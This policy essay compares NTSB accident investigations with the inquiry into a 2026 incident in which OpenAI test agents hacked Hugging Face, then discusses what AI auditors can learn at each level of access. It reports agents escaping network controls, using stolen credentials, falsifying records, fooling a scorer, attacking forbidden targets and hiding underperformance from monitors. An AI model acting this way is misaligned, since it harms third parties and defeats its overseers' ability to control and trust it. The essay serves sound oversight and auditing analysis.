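The NTSB has about 400 employees and investigates some 2,000 aviation accidents and incidents a year, along with about 500 accidents in other kinds of transport, according to the NTSB's *The Party System*. It manages this partly by letting outside organisations join its investigations as "parties". Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2021), a party's employees, activities or products must have had some role in the accident, and it must be able to supply qualified technical staff. After an airliner crash, the parties typically include the airline, the manufacturers of the aircraft and its engines, and the pilots' union. Only the FAA has a right to take part. The NTSB chooses the others, and an organisation it leaves out cannot appeal.

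A party's representatives may not hold legal jobs or act for claimants or insurers. Where practicable, companies must also send people who had no direct involvement in the accident. A manufacturer can therefore send an engineer who understands the fuel pumps, but not the lawyer who will defend it in court.

The parties' engineers help examine the wreckage and explain how the equipment works. The parties must promptly give the NTSB whatever they obtain, and may not release any of it to the public before the NTSB does. An NTSB chairman leads each group of specialists and writes a factual report, which the parties in the group check for accuracy.

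The parties have no role in the analysis. They can submit their view of the cause and their recommendations, which the NTSB puts on the public record. NTSB staff then analyse the evidence, and the board decides on the cause at a public meeting where the parties may not speak.

The NTSB can also compel cooperation. It can enter the accident site, copy records, take possession of evidence, and issue subpoenas that a federal court will enforce. The fines it can impose itself are small (no more than $1,742 in the 2021 rules), so the threat of removing a party from the investigation for withholding information probably matters more. A company that is removed can no longer follow the evidence as a participant or correct mistakes in the factual reports.

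Two other rules are especially relevant to AI. A party that reviews its own procedures because of the accident must give the NTSB the findings, even if its lawyers consider parts of them privileged (legally confidential). The NTSB can also publish a trade secret if it is necessary to support a key finding, after giving the company at least 10 days' notice.

RAND's *Safety in the Skies* (2000), a study of the NTSB, warned that companies have a conflict of interest when they help investigate an accident they will probably be sued over. The NTSB separates facts from analysis, but this only partly solves the problem, because a company can influence the analysis by leaving out facts.

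### TWA Flight 800

On July 17, 1996, a TWA Boeing 747 bound for Paris exploded off Long Island shortly after leaving New York, killing all 230 people on board. The NTSB eventually concluded that fuel vapour had exploded in the centre wing tank. The most likely source of ignition was a short circuit outside the tank, though the investigators could not be certain. Heat sources underneath the tank were a contributing factor.

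The investigators therefore needed to know how hot the tank could get. Boeing was a party and assigned experts from its commercial aircraft division to work with them full-time. GAO's *Transportation Safety* (1999), a letter from Congress's investigators to Senator Charles Grassley, reports that the NTSB asked Boeing to search its records for anything about heating problems in these tanks. The commercial division replied that Boeing had no data from tests of heat build-up in the 747's tank. According to the NTSB, Boeing officials also said early on that the temperature in the tank couldn't rise above a certain level. They backed away from this claim only after tests by Boeing and the NTSB.

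Boeing did have a relevant study. In 1980 its military division had investigated overheating centre wing tanks in the E-4B, the military version of the 747, for the Air Force. The study found a potential safety problem in some circumstances and recommended precautions such as flying with the tank empty. A librarian at a Boeing facility in Oklahoma found it in December 1997 while clearing out old material. The military division gave it to the Air Force, which owned it. The NTSB first heard of the study at an Air Force meeting in March 1999, asked for a copy and received a summary. It got the full study that June, after Grassley's subcommittee intervened.

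CBS News' *Flight 800 Paper Trail* reported at the time that victims' families accused Boeing of withholding the study. The official evidence doesn't establish that anyone withheld it deliberately. Boeing officials admitted to GAO that the NTSB should have received the study in 1996, and blamed human error for an incomplete search. GAO reported this explanation without ruling on anyone's intentions. Boeing (1999) quoted Grassley as saying that GAO had found "no evidence of a conspiracy", but disputed his charge that the company had a pattern of under-reporting safety issues.

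Boeing's chairman also said that the study would not have changed the investigation's outcome. He may well have been right, because the NTSB made its first recommendations about hot fuel tanks in December 1996 without it. But the NTSB's chairman told GAO that the study would have saved time, and that the recommendations might have come sooner if the NTSB had seen it in 1990, when a Boeing 737's centre tank exploded in Manila.

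If Boeing's explanation is true, the case is a harder problem for the party system than a cover-up would be. Removing a dishonest party is easy to justify, but Boeing's experts may have answered honestly from an incomplete search. The NTSB had subpoena power throughout, but a subpoena for the same records might have led to the same incomplete search. The NTSB's tests were a better safeguard because they showed that Boeing's statement about the temperature was wrong.

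### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models bypassed controls meant to keep them off the internet, communicated through unauthorised channels, and broke into Hugging Face's systems and parts of OpenAI's own. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16 without knowing who was responsible. The next day OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to find out whether the intruder had affected its data. On July 20 OpenAI found stolen credentials among files its agents had stored, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced some of them after the attack.

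OpenAI investigated with the help of outside lawyers and several firms it retained to assist them, including the security company CrowdStrike. In its first public notice, OpenAI (2026) said that its Safety and Security Committee would oversee the review. On July 29 it also agreed to a separate investigation by METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems that may be untrustworthy. Two METR employees and one Redwood employee carried it out. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the investigation's terms in unusual detail.

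The investigators and OpenAI agreed on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they concealed their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the test itself contributed. OpenAI added the last question and set the period, June 26 to July 13. The agreement excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, and how OpenAI had handled the incident.

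The three spent six days at OpenAI. They had planned on two, but OpenAI invited them back twice in August, after they had raised questions about the data and pointed out gaps in it. They received more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged and about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning, and they spoke with nine OpenAI researchers. They could request more data but not search OpenAI's systems themselves. They also couldn't run the model that did most of the hacking, because OpenAI had deactivated it. OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't use it either.

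METR took no payment, but OpenAI supplied about $400,000 worth of computing credits for the analysis. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, except a general account of the scope and terms. It limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30, compared with over 100 in the private version, and removed some context about how the main model was trained and used. But the investigators could state at the top of the report whether OpenAI had removed anything else important to their conclusions, and they said it had not.

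Wijk and colleagues also admit that they knew a harsh report might discourage other developers from inviting investigators in, and that this influenced some of their decisions about drafting and redactions, though they stand by their conclusions. NTSB investigators have much less reason to worry about this, because airlines can't choose whether the NTSB investigates a crash.

### What the two reports found

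OpenAI and the outside investigators published their reports on August 26.

| Question | OpenAI | METR and Redwood |
|---|---|---|
| Which models took part? | Mainly an internal research model, with GPT-5.6 Sol | The same two, with about 95% and 5% of the agents |
| Why did the agents attack Hugging Face? | To find solutions to their test tasks | Mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked |
| Did the test contribute? | Yes, because it included impossible tasks | Yes, for the same reason |
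| What warning signs came before July? | Several, from May onwards | Almost entirely out of scope |
| Why did staff not act sooner? | Partial account; a separate review continues | Out of scope |
| Is this part of a wider pattern? | Calls it a rare combination of events | Out of scope |

Agreement between the reports is not fully independent confirmation, because METR and Redwood worked from data that OpenAI supplied, and OpenAI used their analysis in its own report. METR and Redwood did not see OpenAI's report before publication, so they could not check its claims.

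The more informative disagreement is about the agents' motive. OpenAI says the agents cheated by looking for solutions to their tasks. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had worked out how to generate the answers within hours, but wrongly believed that a scorer would also check how they had got them. The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly for information that would help them fool that scorer. This difference affects the remedy, because better protection for the answers would do little to stop agents that already have them. It is also a good sign that the outsiders reached a different conclusion from OpenAI while using its data and working on its premises.

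OpenAI's report gives more detail about the events before the attack. In late May, an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. On June 27, a security alert led staff to the hacking test, but the on-call team advised that stopping it wasn't necessary. In early July, OpenAI found that agents had taken control of an internal service. It took the service offline, made some repairs and resumed hacking tests on July 7, a day before the events that led to the attack. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company missed some warnings and failed to act on others.

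OpenAI acknowledges that some of these signals could have led to an earlier response. It says that the leaders responsible for incidents did not recognise the significance of the agents' messages at the time, but it does not explain why those leaders didn't understand in July a problem that an internal team had seen in May. METR and Redwood could have asked the people involved about this if the agreed scope had allowed it.

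The outside investigators also list several things they could not establish. They estimate that their records covered just over 90 percent of the relevant agents' activity on the main message board. At least 7 percent of the agents' records contained actions the agents had falsified. All the examples the investigators found were obvious, small-scale trials, but they might have missed subtler falsification. They could not rule out that agents altered some records after July 13, when the agents gained further control over OpenAI's systems. They also did not learn why a large share of the agents stopped simultaneously early on July 12.

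The analysis also relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, because many of the records ran to millions of tokens (the chunks of text that a model processes) and three people could not read them all. These agents overlooked data, invented differences between datasets, and tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were examining. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change under an innocent description, and the analysing agent didn't make clear that this was deceptive. Wijk and colleagues didn't catch the analysing agents in an outright lie, but they aren't confident that they would have noticed one.

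### What California and the EU required

California officials said the attack did not meet the threshold for mandatory reporting, according to GovAI. The wording of SB 53 makes that conclusion understandable. The law counts four kinds of event as critical safety incidents. Two, tampering with or stealing a model's weights and losing control of a model, count only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury. Another is harm from a catastrophic risk, with the same high thresholds for deaths, injuries and damage as in the FRONTIER Act. No one has reported such harm from the attack.

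Whether the last kind of incident occurred is more debatable. It covers a model that deceives its developer in order to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially higher risk of catastrophe, but excludes tests designed to elicit such behaviour. The agents falsified records, and OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking, not deception. But in the cases that Wijk and colleagues saw, the agents were trying to trick an automatic scorer rather than people. A regulator could reasonably argue that deceiving the developer's scorer is deceiving the developer, but would still have to show that it raised the risk of catastrophe. Governor Newsom's plan to extend the law to losses of control would remove this doubt.

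OpenAI's notice to the EU led to an investigation by the AI Office. But GovAI notes that EU rules didn't require an independent outside investigation, or require developers to routinely share the lessons with the rest of the industry. The AI Office's legal powers may let it uncover more than METR and Redwood could, though OpenAI's lawyers will presumably be guarded with an enforcer.

The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* notes that Europe's reporting rules may not cover the internal model that carried out most of the breach, a model OpenAI had never intended to release. If so, the clearest duty to report would concern GPT-5.6 Sol, which accounted for about one in 20 agents.

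### The inquiries in Congress and the Australian Parliament

In September, Senator Josh Hawley, the Republican chairman of a Senate subcommittee on disaster management, asked OpenAI for internal communications, technical information and its leaders' reasons for their decisions by October 1. *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* (Kapko, 2026) reports his complaint that the outside investigators had "limited visibility into the circumstances leading to the attack and its aftermath". The agreed scope of their work largely supports his complaint. Scripps News adds that Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Democrat, separately asked OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies the information they needed to assess its models. A company spokesman responded to both senators by referring them to the published report.

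Both letters were requests, but Hawley's could lead to a subpoena. A Senate committee can issue one, usually after a vote or with the agreement of its senior minority member. If a company refuses to comply, the Senate can go to court or refer the matter to the Justice Department for prosecution. Van Hollen could not have issued a subpoena on his own. Hawley will lose his chairmanship in January, when the Democrats take over the Senate, and his successor may drop the inquiry.

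An inquiry also followed in the Australian Parliament, whose committees can generally summon witnesses and demand documents too. Refusal can be a contempt of Parliament, for which either house can jail a person for up to six months or fine a company up to A$25,000. The fine is trivial for OpenAI, and in practice the committees can't compel people who stay outside Australia. So the engineers who could explain the attack on Hugging Face, or the long delay in telling Australia about the break-in at the Services Australia portal, can decline an invitation without much risk.

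Australian law prevents courts from using what a witness tells a parliamentary committee to establish that person's liability. Witnesses before Congress have no such general protection, so an engineer who admitted a mistake there might have the admission used against them at trial. Witnesses therefore have more reason to be candid with an Australian committee, although an American one can compel more of the people who matter in this case.

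Legislators are also under pressure to find someone to blame. Hawley wants the same inquiry to cover the existential risk of new AI products, and asked Altman, "Who is held liable when AI goes rogue?" That is an important question for Congress, but it doesn't help investigators learn why the June alert didn't stop the test.

### Where a subpoena would have helped

An investigator with a subpoena could have started with the agents' first messages to each other in May and followed events to July 19, when OpenAI detected the activity on its own systems. She could have obtained the training records, questioned the on-call staff who let the test continue, read the May team's messages and found out who received them. OpenAI couldn't have kept these subjects out of the inquiry by leaving them out of an agreement. The law that created the investigator's office would determine whether OpenAI could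 still have removed details from the published report.

A subpoena would have been less useful where lawyers' privilege applied. OpenAI retained CrowdStrike to assist its lawyers, as companies often do to keep a security firm's findings confidential, so a court might refuse to make OpenAI hand over some of that work. The NTSB avoids much of this problem by requiring parties to share their internal reviews as a condition of taking part in an investigation. An AI investigator could offer developers the same terms.

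Other gaps took expertise to find. On their first two visits, METR and Redwood worked with the records of about 285 agents, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. For the third visit, OpenAI used a simpler search for any agent that had interacted with the main message board, and supplied 1,196 records that partly overlapped with the first set. The investigators then picked 100 of the agents' messages at random and tried to trace each to the agent that wrote it. This showed that their records included the agents responsible for well over 95 percent of the messages. A similar check might have helped the NTSB in 1996, if its staff had known that Boeing's military division kept separate records and had asked to search those too.

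Some of the work would have needed both legal power and technical expertise. A court could order OpenAI to make the deactivated model available, but someone would still have to design experiments to test whether it attacked outside systems only when its task was impossible. Markey's proposed board, with subpoena power and its own technical staff, could compel access to the model and design the experiments. It would still want help from OpenAI's engineers and from Hugging Face's, who had records of the attack independent of OpenAI.

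The investigators would also need more time. METR and Redwood had expected to spend two days at OpenAI. They did not learn until their third visit that a term they had taken to mean a project phase was the name of an agent, usually one coordinating hundreds of others.

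## What a tester can conclude at each level of access

METR and Redwood examined OpenAI's agents after an attack, while testers mostly work before anything has gone wrong. In both cases, the conclusions depend on what the company lets them see. A tester who can use only the public version of a model can show that it sometimes gives dangerous help, but not that it never will.

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) define terms for different kinds of access in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. With black-box access, an auditor can send inputs to a model and read its outputs. White-box access adds the model's inner workings, including its weights. Outside-the-box access covers information about how the company built and uses the model, such as training data, documentation and internal test results. When they wrote, the publicly known outside audits of the leading models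 had involved little beyond black-box access.

Testers have had deeper access since then, so a finer division is useful. The levels below aren't strictly cumulative, because a company can share logs without weights, or weights without its internal reports.

| What the tester gets | What the tester can check | What the tester must take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Published results | Whether the company's conclusions follow from its figures | That the company ran the tests as described and left out nothing important |
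| Full test reports | Methods, settings and individual runs | That the file is complete |
| Queries to the public model | How the product responds to the inputs tried | How it responds to all other inputs |
| Queries with safeguards off | What the underlying model can do | That the safeguards work in the released version |
| Reasoning records and logs | How the model got its result, and whether it cheated | That the written reasoning reflects what drove the model's actions |
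| Weights | Whether training removed an ability or only suppressed it | How the company uses the model |
| Models used only inside the company | Capabilities and controls before any release | That the company has disclosed every such model |

### Reading the company's own results

A system card is the safety report that a developer publishes with a new model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra was better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at staying within its authorised scope. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, OpenAI's monitoring flagged Astra for serious misbehaviour about half as often as Sol. An outsider can ask whether behaviour on coding tasks predicts behaviour on other tasks, but can't look at the flagged cases or search for ones the monitoring missed.

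A reader also can't find mistakes in the tests themselves. Nearly three weeks after publication, OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on a health benchmark because it had misconfigured the original tests. Someone with the full test files might have noticed the wrong setting. Casper and colleagues add that an auditor who knows what a company has already tested can concentrate on what it hasn't, and that details of the company's methods can reveal shortcuts. But even the full files cover only the tests the company chose to run.

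### Querying the public model

A tester with black-box access can query a model and gather evidence without relying on the company's account. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) presents this access as the minimum for an informative audit, partly because the outputs show how the system behaves.

In one such test, CAISI found two new vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates websites for its users. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), an attacker could have used them to take over a user's session and impersonate the user on other websites. CAISI first thought that the product's defences made both flaws useless to attackers, but it then found a way round those defences, and the complete attack worked about half the time. CAISI attacked the released product, but OpenAI had also given it early access, which helped the team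 understand how the system was built.

Failing to find a flaw is much weaker evidence than finding one. Casper and colleagues point out that testers can try only a tiny share of a model's possible inputs. Testers also can't tell whether a refusal came from the model or from a separate filter around it. The difference matters because a filter works only when people use the model through the company's service, so it wouldn't stop someone who had stolen the weights. A developer that knows the test questions can also train the model to answer those well without fixing the underlying problem.

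### Testing with the safeguards off

To find out what the model itself can do, AISI asks developers for versions without some of the usual protections. OpenAI says that in one such evaluation AISI disabled the classifiers, which are programs that detect and block hacking requests.

In April 2026, AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview on a simulated company network called The Last Ones. An attack on it takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to controlling all of it, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of its 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. The network had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos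 Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once somebody had given it access to the network.

AISI then spent five months building Zero Energy, a harder network with better security and no deliberately planted route through it. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI predicted no model released in 2026 would succeed. On December 1, AISI announced that two had. According to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the target systems in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 runs it finished. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

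Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists AISI's caveats. The network had automatic protection but no security staff or AI system responding to the attack. It lacked recent software updates and had one important Windows protection turned off. A setup mistake also gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which helped review the design, warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation.

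A test without safeguards indicates what could happen if somebody stole the model or got round its protections. It can't show how likely that is, so testers also have to attack the safeguards as deployed to customers. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), OpenAI said it had fixed the universal jailbreak that AISI found in GPT-5.5, but AISI was unable to verify the final configuration. The public therefore had to rely on OpenAI's word that the fix worked.

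### How much ten runs can show

Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, but its true success rate could be well above or below 30 percent. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from roughly 7 to 65 percent. If the true rate were about 7 percent, the model would succeed three or more times in ten attempts 2.5 percent of the time, and if it were about 65 percent, three or fewer successes would be equally rare.

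A result of zero leaves more room for doubt than people tend to expect. If a model succeeds with probability *p* in each independent run, the chance of *n* failures in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 percent gives the highest success rate that the failures leave plausible:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For ten runs without a success, this comes to about 26 percent. To rule out a rate of 1 percent with the same one-sided 95 percent confidence, a tester needs ln 0.05 / ln 0.99, or about 298.1, which means 299 runs without a single success. (A handy approximation is that *n* failures rule out rates above about 3/*n*.)

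A popular model performs so many tasks that a dangerous action in 1 percent of them would happen constantly.

Small samples also make comparisons between models unreliable. AISI first reported that GPT-5.5 had finished The Last Ones in 2 of 10 attempts, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, and in May gave the figure as 3 of 10. A difference of one success is almost no evidence about the model. AISI also counts completed steps, which gives more information about each run because a run that stops at step 30 counts for more than one that stops at step 5.

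By contrast, 12 successes in 12 runs put the true rate above about 78 percent, again with one-sided 95 percent confidence. But the figure applies only to the network as AISI set it up. In every run, the same mistake placed the models too far inside, so even 300 more successes with that setup would not show how they would do from outside. Similarly, 299 clean runs of one scenario are weak evidence about a different one.

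The computing budget affects the result too. For one set of shorter hacking tasks, AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task to compare them over time. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* acknowledges that this limit understates what the models can do. On the simulated networks, AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens and expected scores to keep rising beyond that. A failed test therefore shows only that the model did not complete the task within the budget it was given.

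### Short deadlines and changing versions

Testing before release leaves little time for large samples. Warner's bill would give the NSA at least 21 days with a model, and Hassabis's plan would allow up to 30. GPT-6 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took 42.6 hours and cost $429. In 21 days, one copy could finish 11 such runs, so 299 runs would require 28 copies working at once and cost around $128,000. A government tester could afford that, but the developer would have to supply enough capacity, and staff would still need time to read the results. Limiting how many copies testers can run therefore limits what they can conclude.

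The model may also change during testing. After its first report on Mythos Preview, AISI received a newer checkpoint (a version saved later in development), which finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3. That alone is weak evidence of improvement, because two equally capable versions would differ by at least this much about 37 percent of the time (by Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small samples). But the newer version also finished Cooling Tower, a second simulated network that the earlier one had never completed, in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI rightly concluded that a later version of the same model can change its estimates of what frontier AI can do.

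GPT-6.2 Astra raises a related difficulty. According to TRT Haber's Turkish report *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli*, OpenAI responded to the December results by saying that AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the public version had stricter safeguards. OpenAI may well be right about the safeguards, but the public couldn't check this from AISI's test. AISI also published its results two weeks after the model went on sale. A tester can reduce this problem by recording exactly which version it received and repeating a few important tests on the released version.

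### What reasoning records add

Many models produce a working text, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. Together with logs of the model's actions, this text can show how the model reached a result. That is often more important than the score, which may come from cheating. AISI reported in July that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

Before GPT-6 Astra's release, AISI tested whether it would attack targets outside the scope of a security exercise. The exercise ran in a simulation with the hacking classifiers switched off. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra completed a supply chain attack (tampering with software that other people rely on) in 29.2 percent of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3 percent and GPT-5.5 in none. Astra also created fake identities to deceive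 developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. When AISI rewrote the instructions to clarify which targets were permitted, Astra still occasionally completed an attack on forbidden ones.

Astra often asked for permission first and received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A tester who saw only Astra's actions might have concluded that it had misunderstood the reply. The reasoning makes that explanation less convincing and gives the developer something specific to fix.

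These results are the opposite of OpenAI's comparison, in which Astra kept within its limits better than Sol. Both findings can be true, because ordinary coding tasks offer fewer occasions for an attack and a more capable model will complete some attacks that a weaker one would abandon. But someone with only OpenAI's summary figures would have had little reason to suspect that Astra would do worse than Sol in any setting.

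Reasoning records are also becoming less reliable. OpenAI found that Astra could control its chain of thought better than Sol and was less likely to put incriminating information in it. When OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform on tests without being caught, its monitors failed to detect the underperformance. OpenAI stresses that this doesn't show Astra doing so unprompted, but still concludes that auditors need methods beyond reading the chain of thought.

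### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave differently from usual when it detects that it is being tested. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found signs of test awareness in 41.1 percent of Astra's samples at high reasoning effort, according to Forkast.

Suppose a model recognises 41 percent of its tests as tests and never misbehaves in those. If it misbehaves in 6 percent of all runs, it misbehaves in about 10 percent (0.06 / 0.59) of the runs it did not recognise as tests. That correction is manageable, but if the model recognises exactly the scenarios in which it would otherwise misbehave, testers may find no misbehaviour at all.

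The bias can also go the other way, because a model that has worked out its targets are simulated might attack them more freely, since nobody will get hurt. AISI calls simulation awareness the main limitation of its Astra result and doesn't claim to know how often Astra would do the same outside a simulation. Based on the transcripts and earlier incidents, it says only that such an attempt is possible.

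More realistic tests help, but hiding a test is hard. In April, AISI described putting an open-source agent, OpenClaw, in an isolated environment on its research platform. Despite AISI's initial precautions, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who was operating it and reconstructed a timeline of some of AISI's research.

Evidence from real incidents provides a partial check because they happened outside any simulation a tester designed. AISI found information from past incidents valuable for assessing models, so a good investigator could improve testers' work. AISI also cautions that nobody yet has a reliable way to find new kinds of failure, which will not resemble past ones.

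### Weights and models that stay inside

With the weights, a tester can calculate which changes to an input would push a model towards a harmful answer, instead of guessing. She can also train the model further. Casper and colleagues cite research in which training on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid a model's safety measures. If a little training brings back a dangerous ability, the developer had suppressed the ability without removing it.

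A model's internal activity can also provide evidence that it lacks a particular behavior. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might flatter users by adapting its answers to their politics. A tester with black-box access can compare many conversations, while one with white-box access can also check whether the model's internal activity differs at all between conservative and liberal users. If it doesn't, that is better evidence that the model won't flatter them in this way than any number of answers without such flattery.

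Later research broadly supports the case for deeper access. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to pursue a concealed goal and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only query the model, did not. This was one team's failure on an artificial problem, but the comparison is unusually direct.

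Access to weights has not solved the problem of deliberate underperformance, however. In December 2025, AISI published an exercise in which testers tried ten detection methods on models, some of which researchers had trained to hide their abilities. The testers couldn't reliably tell which models were hiding abilities. Extra training recovered the hidden abilities, but it sometimes also improved models that weren't hiding anything, so improvement alone didn't prove concealment.

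Outsiders know least about models that a company uses only internally. The model that did most of the hacking in the July attack on Hugging Face was one of these, and testing OpenAI's public products would not have revealed it. In Astra's system card, OpenAI describes strict internal controls: encrypted copies of the model, monitoring of everything it does with tools, an alignment test that it must pass before internal use, and an initial period of restricted use. Someone with Astra's weights still couldn't tell whether OpenAI's staff applied these controls. Checking this would require logs, interviews, visits to the company, and a list of internal models that the company is legally required to keep complete.

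### Permission to publish

Testers who work under non-disclosure agreements may learn things they can't disclose. METR and Redwood could at least say whether OpenAI had made important cuts beyond those they described. If a developer can block unwelcome findings and testers can't say so, readers can't tell whether the testers found no problems or the developer suppressed what they found.

Some secrecy is necessary, because publishing an unrepaired flaw would help attackers. But a tester can nearly always disclose which version it tested, what access it had, how many runs it did and what it couldn't check. Casper and colleagues argue that nobody can properly interpret an audit without knowing what access the auditors had and what methods they used. AISI's list of caveats on Zero Energy is a good example, and an access agreement should guarantee the tester's right to publish such a list.

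### Why developers limit access, and what testers can offer

A leaked model could cost its developer billions and give criminals a hacking tool without safeguards. Training methods are trade secrets too, and a tester may later work for a competitor. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy warn in their Council on Foreign Relations article that a body with early access to every company's models would become one of the world's most valuable targets for spies. Companies have also argued that deep access is unnecessary. While lobbying over the EU's AI Act in 2021, Google claimed that there would always be better ways to check an AI system, such as testing inputs and outputs, than direct access to its source code. Casper and colleagues call the claim unsubstantiated.

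AISI's own *Incident Report* supports the security objection. It says that during a routine evaluation, agents with open internet access and some safety filters disabled took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. OpenAI puts the total at 19 events, two involving GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest involving another company's models. Giving testers deep access without good containment can cause the harm they are trying to prevent.

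SecurityBrief UK reports that AISI responded by restricting internet access, adding live monitoring that can stop an agent, and reviewing its test designs so that containment doesn't depend on the model's behavior. AISI ran the Zero Energy test without internet access. This is safer but makes a test less like a real attack, in which the intruder can download tools.

Casper and colleagues propose technical, physical and legal safeguards against leaks. A developer could keep the weights on its own servers and let auditors run their analyses there through a controlled connection. Auditors could develop their tests on a mock version of the model before submitting them to run on the real one. Some requests would still reveal enough to reconstruct the weights, so the developer would need a way to object and someone would have to settle the dispute. If the tester is a public body, an outside arbitrator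 seems better for this than either party.

Auditors could also work in a secure room at the company, as inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency do at nuclear sites. Confidentiality agreements, conflict-of-interest rules and penalties would cover the knowledge they leave with, as they already do for financial auditors. Casper and colleagues note that employees may pose a greater risk of leaks than auditors, because competitors regularly recruit them.

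Testing only on the developer's premises avoids creating a second place from which spies could steal the model, but it also lets the developer watch the tests. The developer could learn which questions the testers ask and train the next model to pass them. A government site would keep the tests private, but it would give spies that second place. A sensible compromise would be to examine the weights at the company and keep the most sensitive test questions on the tester's own computers, sending them to the model through a connection that the developer has agreed not to record. Unless the tester could inspect the developer's logs, it would have to trust the developer to keep that agreement.

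## Advisory bodies without guaranteed access: AISI, the EU's Scientific Panel and the international panels

A tester that has negotiated good terms with a developer can still lose access if the developer or its government changes its mind. In September 2026 Anthropic released a model that AISI had not seen, and the press reported that the White House had asked both Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from AISI until American officials had reviewed them. AISI had no legal right to object, even though it is the best-funded government agency that regularly evaluates such models.

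Public advisers can be short of evidence for different reasons. Some have no access to models and rely on what others publish. Some have access that somebody else can withdraw. Others have to persuade another body to use its legal powers on their behalf.

| Body | Main source of evidence | Who controls that source | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Its own tests, often before release | Developers, and in practice the US government | Others can withdraw access |
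| CAISI | Its own tests, often before release | Developers | Others can withdraw access |
| EU Scientific Panel | Published research, plus whatever the Commission obtains for it | The European Commission | Access runs through another body |
| International AI Safety Report | Published research | Whoever decides what to publish | No access of its own |
| UN scientific panel | Published research | Whoever decides what to publish | No access of its own |

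### AISI's voluntary access from 2023 to mid-2026

The British government had good reasons to do its own testing. Its paper *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* points out that developers' safety research follows no common standard, and that only governments can run some national security tests, because these require very sensitive knowledge. For example, an official who knows which steps in making a nerve agent are secret can check whether a model supplies them, while a company's staff may not know what to look for.

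But the government gave AISI no power to obtain the models. Access depended on a promise leading developers made at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023 to let governments test models before release. The following month, Michelle Donelan, then the technology secretary, presented this to MPs as a landmark agreement (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2023).

In May 2024 Computer Weekly cited Politico reports that, despite the agreement, AISI had been unable to test some developers' models before release. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee called on the next government to name any developer that had refused access and publish the developer's reasons.

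Access then improved. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) quotes Jack Clark, Anthropic's head of policy, as saying that AISI had tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in June 2024. In *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2025 answer to a parliamentary question, Narayan (2025) said AISI had tested over 30 models. That total includes tests both before and after release, so it doesn't show how often developers gave AISI access before release.

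In January 2026, an MP asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given AISI early access to their latest models, as Google DeepMind had with Gemini 3. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, replied that the government does not give "a running commentary" on such tests.

This secrecy weakens the voluntary system, because a developer that turns AISI away risks little embarrassment if nobody outside government hears about it. There is a reasonable case for not revealing that an unreleased model exists, but only until the model goes on sale. The government could then publish whether AISI had tested the model beforehand, for how long, and with what access. This wouldn't require a new law, and it would provide most of what the committee asked for in 2024.

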